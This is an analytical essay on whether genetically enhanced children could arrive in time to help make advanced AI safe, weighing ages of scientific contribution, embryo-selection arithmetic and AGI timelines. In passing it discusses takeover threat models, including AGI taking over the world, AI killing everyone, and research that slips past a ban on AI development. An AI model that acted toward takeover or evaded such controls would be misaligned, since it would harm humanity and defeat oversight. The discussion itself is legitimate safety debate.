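# The age at which scientists do their major work, and how long genetically enhanced children would take to contribute to research

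## The question, and the ages and dates it depends on

Some researchers and campaigners propose to raise the intelligence of future children by genetic means, either by choosing among embryos or by changing their DNA. One of their reasons is that abler people might solve problems that have defeated everyone so far, in particular the problem of making advanced artificial intelligence safe. The proposal has an obvious weakness: children take decades to become scientists, and AI may transform the world before they do. Whether the children could help in time depends on a short sum:

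year of birth + age at contribution = year of arrival

The year of arrival then has to fall before the date of transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. An enhanced cohort is the group of children born in a given year after genetic selection or editing for higher expected ability. The maturation lag is the number of years between their birth and their first research contributions.

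*Age and Great Invention*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2008), estimates that eminent innovators started their careers at about 23 around 1900 and about 31 around 2000, and that the recent peak is at about 40. A child born in 2030 would reach those ages in 2053, 2061 and 2070. Two people who agree about genetics and AI could therefore give dates 17 years apart for the same child, depending on what they mean by "contribute". The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who advocates the genetic route, describes the objection to it as a delay of "at least 15 or 20 years while the kids grow up" in his 2026 *FAQ* on whether AI is coming too soon for the method to help. For a child born in 2030, that means 2045 or 2050, but few people are doing original research at 15 or 20.

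If transformative AI came in 2060 (a year chosen only for the arithmetic), someone who starts research at 31 would have to be born by 2028 to start before then. A person born in 2028 would have only about a year to work, so a useful contribution would require an earlier birth. The enhancement technique would have to be ready at least the length of a pregnancy before that.

Neither the age nor the AI date is really a single number. People born in the same year start at different ages, and nobody knows when transformative AI will come. A better statement of the comparison is the probability

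P(T > B + a)

where T is the year of transformative AI, B the year of birth and a the age at contribution. Adding a year to either B or a lowers this probability by the chance that T falls in that extra year. A year lost in developing the technique costs exactly as much as a year added to a doctorate.

### Why anyone links genetics to AI safety

According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before turning to genetics. The institute studies how to keep AI from destroying humankind. He concluded that he was not clever enough to work this out, and that probably nobody alive was.

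The main technical problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims people want it to, even when it is more capable than they are. In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen argues that progress on alignment is limited by a lack of insight and careful thought, which money will not supply. If he is right, the remedy is more people of very high ability. He calls any method of producing them human intelligence amplification, a term that also covers brain implants, drugs and other interventions in adults. If alignment proves too hard even for enhanced people, he thinks they might still reduce the danger in other ways, such as keeping a ban on dangerous AI research in force or improving how societies make decisions.

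This is a hope, and it assumes that intelligence is what is missing. Benson-Tilsen writes that wisdom, persistence and philosophical insight may matter too, and are probably harder to raise by design. He replies that among a large number of enhanced people, some will have those qualities by chance. If the plan needs large numbers, the relevant year of birth is the one in which such births become common, which could be long after the first enhanced baby is born.

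More people of exceptional ability could also mean more people able to build a dangerous AI. Several people raised this possibility with Benson-Tilsen, who discusses it, under the name tsvibt, in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). Arriving in time is therefore necessary for the proposal to work as intended, but not sufficient.

### The genetic methods

All of the methods rely on polygenic prediction, the estimation of a trait from many DNA variants at once. Intelligence has no single gene. It varies with a very large number of variants, each of which has a tiny average effect. Researchers estimate those effects by comparing the genomes of many people with their test results or years of schooling. To score a new genome, they count how many copies of each variant it contains (none, one or two), multiply each count by the estimated effect, and add up:

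score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

where x is the number of copies and β the effect. The score is an expectation, and two people with the same score can differ a great deal. The estimated effects are imperfect, and upbringing and luck matter as well.

Embryo selection applies such scores to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises eggs outside the body. The clinic takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. The clinic does not alter any DNA, so the gain cannot exceed the difference between the couple's best embryo and their average one, and they may have only a handful to choose from.

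Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, an egg, a sperm or a cell that develops into an egg or sperm. Every cell of the resulting child carries the change, along with any editing mistakes, and the child can pass the change on. Editing an adult's body changes only some cells, and the changes normally aren't inherited. Unlike selection, editing can introduce variants that neither parent has.

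*A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project*, a fundraising post for a group that promotes these technologies, collectively called reprogenetics, defines them as genetics and reproductive technology that let parents make genomic choices for their future children. Benson-Tilsen uses "strong" reprogenetics to mean a more ambitious combination of steps. It would begin with in vitro gametogenesis, which means growing eggs or sperm in the laboratory from other cells, or with another way of giving cells the chemical marks on DNA that normal development requires. Scientists would then select over several rounds of meiosis, the cell division that shuffles the parents' chromosomes, or choose individual chromosomes, or edit the same cell line many times with CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place.

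The year of birth depends on whether the children are born through one round of embryo selection or strong reprogenetics. Benson-Tilsen's argument about AI concerns world-class intellects. A cohort with a modest average gain could be born much earlier than a cohort of world-class intellects, so its birth date should not be used to calculate when the latter would start contributing to research.

### Which age counts as a contribution

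At least six figures are in use for "the age at which scientists contribute", and people who discuss the subject often quote whichever one they have at hand.

Age at first publication is the easiest age to look up. It may come before a scientist has finished training, since students are often co-authors, and it shows very little about who had the ideas. The end of formal training usually means the age at which a person receives a doctorate. Jones treats the doctorate as only a rough boundary between learning and research. Some people do original work before it, and many spend years afterwards in junior posts that are partly training.

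The start of the active career, for which 31 is the recent estimate, is a statistical quantity. No one observes it directly. Jones infers it from the ages at which people produced great achievements, by which he means research that later won a Nobel Prize and inventions that histories of technology list. He supposes that the average innovative potential x of people aged a is the product of two curves:

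x(a) = L₁(a) × L₂(a), with L₁(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − μ)/ω))

L₁ is the share of people who have finished training by age a, and it rises from near zero to near one in an S-shape. L₂ is the average potential of those who have finished, and it declines late in life. The start of the active career is μ, the mean age at which training ends, and ω measures how widely people vary around that mean. L₁ is exactly one half when a equals μ, so a start at 31 means that half of the people have begun by that age, some of them several years earlier. The start age is therefore a poor guide to the earliest contribution that a large cohort might make.

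Peak age is the age at which x(a) is highest, where a person's chance of a major contribution is greatest. The mean age at great achievement sounds like the same thing, but it depends on the make-up of the population too. In Jones's model the probability that a given discovery comes from someone aged a is

Pr(a) = p(a)x(a) / Σ p(a′)x(a′)

where p(a) is the proportion of people who are that age and the sum in the denominator runs over all ages. When a country acquires more scientists in their fifties, more of its discoveries will come from people in their fifties, even if each of them is no more likely than before to make one. The mean can thus rise while the peak stays where it was. An enhanced cohort consists of people who are all the same age, so for the purpose of dating its work the start and the peak are more informative than the mean.

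The last age is the one at which a scientist receives a prize, which depends more on committees than on research. The career of the physicist Francis Halzen shows how far this age can be from the others. Halzen was born on 23 March 1944 and took his doctorate at Louvain in 1969, according to the Balzan Foundation's *Bio-bibliography*. He then worked at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, before joining the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 1972 (The Indian Express, *Harvard to KU Leuven*, 2026). His best-known idea was a way to detect neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything but rarely hit an atomic nucleus, which can produce a flash of blue light. *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Fattaruso, 2026) describes how he and John Learned sketched a detector that would detect these flashes deep in Antarctic ice. The sketch became the IceCube observatory,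 which made the first detections of high-energy neutrinos from beyond the solar system 25 years later.

| Event in Halzen's career | Year | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Master's degree | 1966 | 22 |
| Doctorate | 1969 | 25 |
| Joins the University of Wisconsin–Madison | 1972 | 28 |
| Paper with the sketch of the detector | 1988 | 44 |
| First detections | 2013 | 69 |
| Nobel Prize | 2026 | 82 |

The "age at great achievement" is ambiguous for Halzen. Jones dates an achievement by the year of the key research, not the year of the award, and takes the middle year where a Nobel citation seems to cover several contributions. Halzen's citation mentions both his contributions to the observatory and the discovery. If one counts from the sketch to the detections, the rule gives a date around 2000, when he was about 56 and neither event took place. His CV, IceCube's *Francis Halzen*, lists the 1988 paper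 and the 2013 discovery papers separately among more than a thousand publications, and treating them separately is probably more sensible. For the dispute about enhanced children, his age in 1988 (44) is the relevant one if a good idea is enough, and his age in 2013 (69) is relevant if the idea is worth little until someone has shown that it works. An idea in AI safety may well be quicker to test than one that requires an observatory under the South Pole, though some could need long experiments.

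Like Halzen, other laureates waited a long time for the prize. Shoba notes in *The 2026 science Nobels went to decades-old discoveries* (2026) that all the science prizes that year came two to four decades after the work. Georg Nagel, who shared the medicine prize, was born in 1953 and finished his doctorate in 1988, at 34 or 35, about ten years older than Halzen was when he finished his. Nagel was in his late forties when he helped to identify the light-sensitive protein that won him the prize, and over 70 when he received it. Using laureates' ages at the award to estimate when genetically enhanced children would contribute to research would therefore make the estimate decades too late.

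Many large studies of scientific careers do not use age since birth at all. The databases that index journal articles record when each article appeared and generally hold no birth dates for authors. Researchers therefore count the years since an author's first indexed publication, or sometimes since the doctorate, and call the result academic age. To convert it one needs a further number:

age since birth = age at first publication + academic age

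An academic age of 10 means an actual age of 40 for a scientist who first published at 30, but 30 for one who started at 20. Halzen's academic age was 19 when he published his sketch, counting from his doctorate. Converting academic age to actual age is least reliable in fields where scholars write books or publish in journals that the databases leave out, because their first indexed article may come long after their first real work.

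The time enhanced children would take to contribute to research is counted from birth. Even if scientists do their best work in, say, their second decade of publishing, we can't estimate the year when enhanced people would do theirs without knowing when they would begin to publish, which is one of the points in dispute.

### Which AI date the children have to beat

The AI side of the comparison is no better defined. "Transformative AI", "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "automated research" refer to different events, though they are often used interchangeably. Transformative AI is defined by its effects. A system counts if it changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, however it works. AGI is defined by what a system can do, but definitions vary. Mother Jones (2026), reporting on the people who connect gene editing with AI, describes it as a fully autonomous system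 with a general mission rather than a single task. Many people use the term more loosely, for any AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* uses it much more strictly, for systems that learn and reason flexibly in new situations and can improve themselves, to the point where they would probably take over the world soon after their creation. He adds that AGI in this sense probably does not exist yet, which leaves open whether AI that meets a weaker definition does.

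Automated research is research that AI systems carry out with little or no human help. Some writers use the term only for research on AI itself, and others for all of science. Automated AI research could come first and speed up everything else. AI could also transform the economy through routine work while people still do the most original science, or an AGI could exist in a laboratory for some time before the outside world changes much.

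The calculation depends on the date after which a human researcher can no longer affect how the development of AI turns out, and none of the three terms refers to exactly that. If AI systems were already doing all the useful work on alignment by 2061, a person who started that year would have little to add, even if the economy looked ordinary. An AGI in Benson-Tilsen's sense would end the opportunity more abruptly. But if a company announced AGI by some lenient standard in 2055 and life continued much as before, the child born in 2030 might still have plenty to do at 31. Two forecasters who agreed about everything AI will do, year by year, could give dates for "AGI" decades apart because one of them used the word more strictly.

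## The case that enhanced children would come too late

The argument that enhanced children would arrive too late to help with AI has four premises:

1. No cohort with a large genetic gain in ability exists yet.
2. People need two to four decades from birth before they do research that matters.
3. Transformative AI will probably arrive sooner than that.
4. Once it has arrived, or once AI systems do the research themselves, nothing the children contribute can change how things turn out.

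If all four hold, the children can do nothing about the danger from AI, however able they are. This conclusion does not affect other reasons for wanting the technology, such as preventing disease. It also covers only what the children themselves would do, not how the prospect of them might affect people who are already adults.

### No cohort yet

Companies already sell embryo selection for intelligence. Mother Jones reported that Nucleus, an American startup, says it can screen embryos for IQ for a few thousand dollars on top of the cost of IVF. Some parents may therefore already have children they chose partly for predicted IQ. The first premise still holds because the gains are so small. The same report cites a 2019 article in *Cell* that calculated an average gain of 2.5 IQ points from screening five embryos. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, based on the methods of 2016 and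 2017, put the upper limit at 9 points for choosing the best of ten embryos.

Most of the gap between these figures comes from the accuracy of the genetic score. In the usual simplified model

gain = 15 × m × √(v/2)

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ and m is the expected lead of the best embryo over the average one, in standard deviations (about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten). The last quantity, v, is the share of the variance in IQ that the score predicts across the population. The formula halves it because brothers and sisters have only about half the genetic variance of unrelated people. With v at a third, roughly Gwern's assumption, the best of ten embryos gains a little over 9 points. A gain of 2.5 points from five embryos corresponds to a v of only about 4%.

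Benson-Tilsen has a much higher target. In the discussion under his *FAQ*, he describes it as letting parents safely give a child an expected IQ of about 175, about that of a one-in-a-million genius. Even with v at a third, parents of average intelligence would need an embryo whose score was 12 standard deviations above the average for its siblings, which no clinic will ever see. Producing a cohort of such children requires repeated selection or extensive editing, and Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and China all prohibit editing embryos for reproduction. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui defied the ban in 2018, but he altered a gene linked to HIV infection and was not trying to raise intelligence. Bootstrap Bio, a company that openly hoped to modify intelligence, has closed for lack of money. Benson-Tilsen himself lists several things that nobody yet knows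 how to do, including growing eggs and sperm entirely in the laboratory and keeping the genomes of cultured cells from degrading.

### Better techniques do not shorten childhood

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, made an early attempt to estimate how soon selection could matter. They expected it to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years, or until 2064. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, covered AI forecasts. According to *SRG 4*, a post for an online reading group on the book, its view was that experts tended to expect human-level AI around the middle of the century. Together, the two estimates put human-level AI before the end of a period in which selection alone would probably not have had drastic effects.

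*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* does allow for large effects, but they would accumulate over several generations. If a generation takes 25 years, the children of the fifth round of selection are born a century after the children of the first. Shulman had already described a way to avoid this delay in 2009, called iterated embryo selection. Scientists would select embryos, derive eggs and sperm from the embryos' stem cells, combine these into new embryos, and select again, all in the laboratory. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* explains that this would fit several generations of selection into a fraction of the time one person takes to grow up.

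It would remove the waits between generations, but the final embryo would still have to grow up and be educated at the ordinary speed. Better techniques can therefore make the gain much larger and bring the first birth forward, but they don't shorten the time the child takes to mature.

Advocates accept this. In an online exchange, one supporter of embryo editing gave even odds that something would work within three to five years, and allowed more than 15 years after that for the children to grow up. The same person saw slow development as an advantage over AI, because society would have more than one chance to correct its mistakes. Benson-Tilsen gives a similar figure of 15 to 20 years, but critics can fairly reply that Jones's estimates for eminent innovators are much higher.

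High ability might not shorten the training much either. One commenter on the *FAQ* compares enhanced researchers to champions at the board game Go, who spend a large part of their lives practising and cannot extend those lives. If progress on alignment depends on years spent with the problem, a gifted 20-year-old is still a beginner. Benson-Tilsen agrees that education matters, but doesn't see why that means raising intelligence would have little effect. However, he has also written, from his own experience, that it apparently takes years of work on alignment just to get through the wrong preconceptions, which gives the commenter some support.

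### Why the date of AI matters most

Benson-Tilsen concedes in the *FAQ* that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. He disputes only how confident anyone should be that it will. Mother Jones reports that he puts the odds that AGI will have turned against humanity by 2050 at around 20%. His odds of AGI existing by then would be higher, since an AGI might exist and do no harm.

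Of the four premises, the date of AI's arrival affects the conclusion most. Raising the age at contribution from 20 to 40 delays the children's contribution by 20 years, but forecasts of transformative AI differ by more than that. If AI is five years away, the children would come too late even if the technique worked tomorrow and they did original research at 15. If AI is a century away, the technique could be delayed by 20 years and the children could first contribute at 40, with decades to spare.

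Arriving just before AI would not be enough either. The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes this point although its authors want more investment in enhancement. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Why would making humans smarter help?*, enhancement might make alignment solvable if a large number of enhanced researchers had years or decades to work on it. Enhanced people probably could not manage it quickly, in an arms race with the rest of the AI industry. The probability in question is then

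P(T > B + a + w)

where w is the number of years the researchers need once they have started, and the other terms are as before. For a child born in 2030 who starts at 31 and needs ten years, AI must not come before 2071.

The children might also make AI arrive sooner. *New Paper* (2013), a note by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on a preprint of Shulman and Bostrom's article, observes that work on AGI is easier to divide among many researchers than work on making AGI safe. If so, a sudden supply of very able people would speed up AGI work more than safety work, and once the children started, they would have less time to contribute than expected. MIRI thought the net effect on safety could be good or bad.

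### What could be left to do afterwards

The fourth premise gets less attention than the third, perhaps because it seems obvious. If AI destroys humankind or takes control of the world, no researcher can do anything about it afterwards. If AI is both safe and more capable than people, the problem the children were meant to solve no longer exists.

Intermediate outcomes are also possible. A commenter on the *FAQ* expects that within a few years AI systems will begin to build their own successors without human help, but will be slow to learn new skills. Rapid self-improvement could still be many years away, and humans might find the missing ideas before the machines do. In this scenario, AGI has arrived by the commenter's definition, but a good human researcher can still affect the outcome. Benson-Tilsen called it a "weird middle ground" and doubted that such a system would fully count as AGI.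 The scenario is speculative, but to rule it out, the critic has to claim that all the important decisions will be made soon after AGI arrives.

### Who holds this view

Much of the evidence that people hold this view comes from Benson-Tilsen, who argues against it. He says in the comments on the *FAQ* that he has spoken with "tens" of people who gave short AGI timelines as a main reason for thinking reprogenetics wouldn't help. He has also written that funders told him several times they did not want to fund reprogenetics because AGI was coming too soon for it to matter. These are his recollections of private conversations, and the funders may well have had other reasons they preferred not to mention.

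Another commenter thinks the timing argument hardly affects whether the research happens. Societies could have bred people for intelligence long ago, or cloned the cleverest in recent decades, and the commenter thinks law and stigma, which have nothing to do with AI, stopped them. Both views could be right. Law and stigma would keep most money away, while short timelines would deter the small group of donors who worry about AI and might otherwise have ignored the stigma.

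Mother Jones' *Genetically Engineered Happiness Probably Doesn’t Mean Fewer Geniuses* (2015) also calls the attempt to engineer geniuses a dead end, because "Artificial intelligence will get there first." This was a passing guess that machines would make the geniuses superfluous. Yudkowsky and Soares instead expect AI to kill everyone if companies keep developing it, and the supplement to their book calls making people smarter than Einstein "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032". They accept the timing argument if AI development continues, but they conclude that governments must stop it, and they support enhancement after that. A commenter on the *FAQ* recalls that Yudkowsky has also said he would prefer gene therapy in adults, because waiting for babies to grow up takes too long, though this is second-hand.

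### Worthless, or only worth less

People who say that enhanced children would come too late may be making the strong claim that work on the technology is worthless as a defence against dangerous AI, or the moderate claim that the same money and talent would do more good elsewhere.

The strong version of this argument, that the work is worthless rather than probably too late, requires a funder to be nearly sure both that AI will come early and that nobody can influence it afterwards. Benson-Tilsen suspects that the funders who turned him down had no definite probability in mind, but that if they did, it might be something like a 90% chance of AGI within 20 years. That would still leave a 10% chance that the children would have more than 20 years, and a 10% chance of a large benefit can be worth paying for.

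A participant in the discussion under *SRG 4* gave a moderate version in 2014. Enhanced people might reduce the risk of human extinction, "assuming we last long enough for them to mature, of course", but so few resources were going into AI risk that it made no sense to divert any of them to biology. In symbols, the moderate version holds whenever

q × G < A

where q is the probability that the children arrive in time to be useful, G is the reduction in risk that a given sum spent on genetics would buy if they do, and A is the reduction that the same sum would buy if spent on the best alternative. If there is an 80% chance that AI comes first and leaves nothing to do, q is 0.2, and genetics has to be more than five times as effective as the alternative to be the better use of the money. If the chance is only 60%, it still has to be two and a half times as effective. AI's early arrival therefore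 only has to be probable for the moderate version to survive, although the handicap shrinks as the probability falls. Benson-Tilsen complains that funders ought to care whether the chance of AGI within 20 years is 90% or 40%, and the inequality bears him out. If the children need just over 20 years, the hurdle falls from ten times to less than twice. A funder who accepts the lower figure may have to change his mind, but he does not have to.

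Private investment strengthens the moderate version of the case. Mother Jones reports that Preventive, an embryo-editing company, started in 2025 with $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The company says it aims to prevent disease, but Benson-Tilsen himself says that the technology for lowering the risk of disease is almost identical to the technology for raising intelligence, apart from the choice of genes. If other people will pay for most of the development anyway, a donation motivated by concern about AI would only bring the technology somewhat sooner. The donation would make more difference if these companies never attempted the ambitious methods needed to produce a cohort of world-class intellects, and they might not.

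Unlike the strong version, the moderate version depends on there being a better use for the money. The participant in the 2014 discussion assumed that direct work on AI risk was one, but added that this might change if more resources went to it. Benson-Tilsen believes that unenhanced people cannot solve alignment in time. If that is true, A is close to zero for ordinary alignment research, and even a small q can justify spending on genetics instead. Two donors who both put q at 0.2 can therefore reach opposite decisions if only one of them believes that today's researchers can make AI safe.

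## The case for going ahead despite the delay

People who want to go ahead do not dispute that the children would take years to grow up. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ*, the fullest reply to the timing objection, argues that the date of AGI is too uncertain to justify giving up on enhancement, which could be worth paying for even if AGI will probably come first. He calls it a collection of arguments for one side, some of which assume that alignment is very difficult. In a separate post, he lists ways enhancement could make matters worse.

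### How much of AI's ability is copied

Benson-Tilsen thinks it makes little sense to be more than about 80% confident that AGI will come within 15 years. People who are that confident usually point to how fast AI has improved and how much it now helps with AI research. He answers the first point with a distinction from psychology between fluid intelligence, the ability to work out something new, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has already acquired. Companies train AI systems on huge quantities of human writing, and the systems do well at roughly those things for which there are plenty of human examples. In his view, the systems have mostly copied people's crystallised intelligence. They still need far more examples than a person does to learn something, and they are worse at coming up with good new concepts. Their rapid progress is therefore weak evidence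 that researchers already have most of the ideas AGI requires. On the second point, he expects AI to speed up coding, but he doesn't think coding is what holds back the most important research.

Results from 2026 make this harder to maintain. A commenter on the *FAQ* complained that Benson-Tilsen's main arguments against short timelines date from 2023 and 2025. They pointed out that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Astra have since discovered new theorems and new ways to break into computers, and that Claude Opus 5 made a breakthrough on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar game-like environments. A system that proves a new theorem cannot have copied the proof, although it may have built it from methods it learned from people.

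Benson-Tilsen replied that he had never expressed much doubt that current AI research would produce theorem provers, good ARC scores or computer hacking. That is fair, but it leaves him relying on a shorter list of things AI cannot do. Another commenter described how a system can go beyond its examples when developers set it problems and reward correct solutions, even if they don't know how to solve the problems themselves.

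Mathematics suits this method because a computer can check a proof. Open-ended research is harder to score, and a researcher also has to decide which problems to work on. The same commenter thinks AI systems cannot yet find the gaps in their own abilities and set themselves problems that would fill those gaps, but expects the models of 2031 to be able to learn how. Benson-Tilsen found parts of this plausible, but replied that training on human text does not teach many of the skills behind human thought.

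Current systems clearly do more than copy, but Benson-Tilsen seems to be right that this is far from enough to justify near-certainty about AGI within 15 years. However, he can't know how long the missing ideas will take to find, and the lack of a good argument for 15 years is not evidence that AGI will take 50.

### If AI comes very soon

Benson-Tilsen next borrows the idea of an "out" from card games, meaning a card that could still win the hand. A losing player should play as if the out will come, because otherwise the hand is lost anyway. Similarly, he thinks hardly anything will help if AGI is five years away and alignment is hard, so people should put their effort into the futures where it can help.

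The inequality for the moderate version of the timing objection, q × G < A, shows what this argument requires. A was the reduction in risk that the same money would buy elsewhere. Let A₁ be that reduction if AI comes before the children can help, and A₂ the reduction if it comes later. Genetics is then the better use of the money when

qG > (1 − q)A₁ + qA₂

If nothing works in the short futures, A₁ is zero, so q cancels out and the condition becomes G > A₂. A funder who is 95% sure that AI will come first should then make the same choice as one who is 5% sure. But if A₁ is more than zero, q matters a great deal. With q at 0.2, G has to exceed A₂ by more than four times A₁.

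A₁ is probably not zero. If AI is close, people can campaign for a halt, which Benson-Tilsen himself calls a top priority. If AGI arrives in 2033, a biologist who has spent seven years on stem cells will have done nothing about it, whereas seven years of work on regulation might have delayed it. A moderator who featured the post on the forum expects AGI sooner than Benson-Tilsen does, but thought the argument should persuade even people with short timelines. The moderator made an exception for anyone who believes that people today can still change the outcome if AGI comes soon, which includes most people who work on AI safety.

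*How to Make Superbabies* (2025) is an essay by the co-founder of a gene-editing company, who writes as GeneSmith. GeneSmith gives a greater than 50% chance that AI will have taken over the world before the first genetically enhanced children grow up, and expects gene editing to be strategically important in perhaps 10–20% of futures. The essay still recommends the work because, by GeneSmith's estimate, significant progress would cost only tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. GeneSmith had a stake in that estimate, being about to raise $8 million for the company.

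### What a halt would be for

The leaders of MIRI support enhancement even though they do not believe that AI is far away. MIRI's *The Problem* does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and says it would be moderately surprising if such AI were still two decades away. MIRI's leaders want governments to stop AI development first. According to a footnote in MIRI's strategy (2024), Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of ability. They think people should enhance themselves, for example by uploading (running a copy of a brain on a computer), and that the smarter people could then work out alignment. The halt would have to last long enough for this to happen. The supplement to their book, *If Anyone Builds It*, more tentatively calls enhancement one of several strategies for the period after a shutdown, and admits that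 it might well not work.

Benson-Tilsen expects any ban on AGI research to have gaps. *HIA and X-risk part 2* divides the research into "Red" work, which scales up proven methods in big training runs, and "Blue" work, which looks for new ideas. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its chips and electricity use, but a theorist with an ordinary computer is hard to detect. A ban could therefore stop Red research while Blue research carried on, and sooner or later someone would find a way to build AGI that the ban didn't cover. If nobody had used the pause to prepare, the danger would be as great as before.

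In *How to Make Superbabies*, GeneSmith makes a similar argument but does not assume the halt is deliberate. A war that destroyed the chip factories, or an AI disaster, could also delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). GeneSmith presents enhanced children as a backup plan for such a world and complains that nobody has another.

This argument depends less than the others on forecasts of AI progress, since governments (or a war) would set the date. But it does depend on a halt in frontier development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes four possible courses for AI policy, and only one could lead to a halt. The other three are an American national project to build superintelligence first, light regulation, and rival countries sabotaging or threatening each other's AI projects.

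A halt could also end before the children were ready. Rodriguez and Cox present *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown. People solve alignment over a cautious decade, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. A child born in 2030 would then be ten years old. Enhanced people are unnecessary if ordinary researchers can solve alignment in a decade without a race. Otherwise, Plan A ends too soon for enhanced people to help. Only those who share Yudkowsky's and Benson-Tilsen's pessimism about unenhanced researchers would see enhancement as the natural use of a halt.

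Some critics doubt that even enhanced researchers could make AI safe. The post *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* questions whether someone with an IQ of 200 could control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. Those numbers mean little, since IQ ranks people against each other, but the worry is reasonable. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* would make a safe AI first, then use it to develop enhancement quickly and safely. That would be faster, but it assumes that someone has already solved the problem the enhanced people are meant to solve.

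### A small field

Benson-Tilsen asks whether you would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the third working on human enhancement. The figures are rough, but the reasoning is familiar from economics. The first people to enter a field take the best opportunities, so later entrants add less. Suppose the benefit from n workers is V = k ln n, where k measures how much the field matters. One more worker then adds about k/n. AI safety would have to matter a thousand times as much as enhancement for its 3,000th worker to add as much as enhancement's third.

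He also explains how the neglect could persist even if everyone were right about AI. Each donor works out which field is best and gives to that one, without checking how much funding it already has. The second-best field then gets almost nothing, although some of the money would do more good there.

The logarithm overstates how much an extra person adds to a field that needs laboratories. *How to Make Superbabies* describes super-SOX, a modified protein that may allow scientists to grow an embryo from edited stem cells. Its inventor, Sergiy Velychko, needed $4 million to test it in monkeys, and GeneSmith had raised about $100,000. A third person would not add much without the remaining money. Other parts of the field are less neglected. Conception, a startup that is trying to make human eggs from stem cells, had raised $38 million, and infertile couples would be a market for the eggs even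 if nobody wanted cleverer children.

The neglect of this field may also be a warning sign. A commenter on the *FAQ* thought that a young person who cares about AI safety might achieve less by choosing a field that most countries restrict and the public dislikes. Benson-Tilsen sees the same hostility as an opportunity, because hardly anyone has made an organised case for the technology. He may be right, but the campaign would have to succeed before clinics could start, adding to the years the children need to grow up.

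### A reason not to build AGI

AI companies justify AGI by what it could bring, such as cures for diseases, longer lives and cheap energy. Benson-Tilsen argues in his earlier post, written under the name tsvibt, that millions of human geniuses could provide these things without the risk of AGI. If people found a plan for producing such geniuses credible, the public case for AGI might weaken long before any of the children grew up.

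He doesn't expect the effect to be large, because many AI developers probably want money, power or status and would find another justification for their work. The two options are also poor substitutes, since someone with cancer, or an investor, has little reason to give up AI this decade for scientists who might start work in the 2060s. Commenters suggested that safer and easier reproduction could also help by leading more AI researchers to have children and so take fewer risks. One of them became less sure after learning that many senior researchers at the leading AI companies already have children.

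The plan could even backfire. Benson-Tilsen's own list of dangers in *HIA and X-risk part 2* includes AI companies hurrying for fear that enhanced people will overtake or stop them. Governments might also hurry if a rival country had the technology and did not share it.

### Enhancing adults instead

Those who find the timing objection convincing may prefer to enhance adults, who have already grown up and may already be experts. Adult enhancement helps first if

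R₁ + t < R₂ + 1 + a

where R₁ and R₂ are the years in which the adult and germline techniques are ready, t is the time an enhanced adult needs to learn to use the new ability, and the 1 allows roughly for pregnancy. If t is 2 and a is 31, the adult technique could be ready 29 years after the germline one and still help sooner. Even with a at 20, it could be 18 years behind.

Benson-Tilsen accepts the logic and says in the *FAQ* that he would probably drop reprogenetics for a project to enhance adults if one existed on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without one, he expects adult methods to take decades, mainly because nobody knows how to make an adult brain much cleverer. Geneticists can compare the genomes of enormous numbers of people, but there are no comparable data on adult interventions. A researcher who tried one might wait a year for a single result, which would be hard to interpret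 because people get better at intelligence tests with practice. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe but not whether it would make a person better at mathematics. The adult brain has also lost much of the flexibility of a child's. It is hard to deliver drugs, cells or electrodes on a large scale through the skull and the blood-brain barrier, which keeps many substances in the blood from reaching the brain.

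Money is a further difficulty for enhancing adults. Parents will pay for healthier children, and the same techniques would also work for intelligence. The methods for adults, which include drugs, gene editing, cell transplants and implants, have less in common with one another, and he sees no comparably large market for any of them.

Commenters who favour adult methods reply that adults, unlike unborn children, can consent, which also makes the politics and the law easier, and that an adult trial gives an answer much sooner. On consent, Benson-Tilsen replies that parents already make many choices for children who cannot be asked. On speed, he argues that germline methods probably do not need a full trial, because natural variation already provides the data. This second reply is weaker. Natural variation shows what each variant does in ordinary genomes, but almost nobody has ever had hundreds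 more of the favourable ones than their parents, and he lists the effect of pushing a genetic score that far among the unknowns. If doctors had to watch one cohort grow up before they went further, the germline method would have the slowest experiments of any method.

Supporters of adult enhancement disagree on the method. Soares and Yudkowsky mention uploading, and *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* also considers it the most likely to work, provided that nobody uses the same computing power to build superintelligence first. It suggests that a brain implant good enough to help would probably require chips that were already superintelligent. Benson-Tilsen agrees that uploading would work, but thinks it is very dangerous and would take longer than reprogenetics. Another commenter suggested preventing dementia and similar diseases, which has the support of drug companies and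 would keep experienced researchers working. Benson-Tilsen welcomes this but wants to multiply the number of geniuses, which he says it can't do.

He admits that he could easily be wrong about adults, and elsewhere says that implants or signalling molecules could in theory be much faster. The reason to favor enhancing children is that germline methods are more likely to work at all. But for someone who thinks AGI is 20 years away, a method that is sure to work in 40 years is less useful than one with a small chance of working in 15.

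### Whether abler people would bring AGI closer

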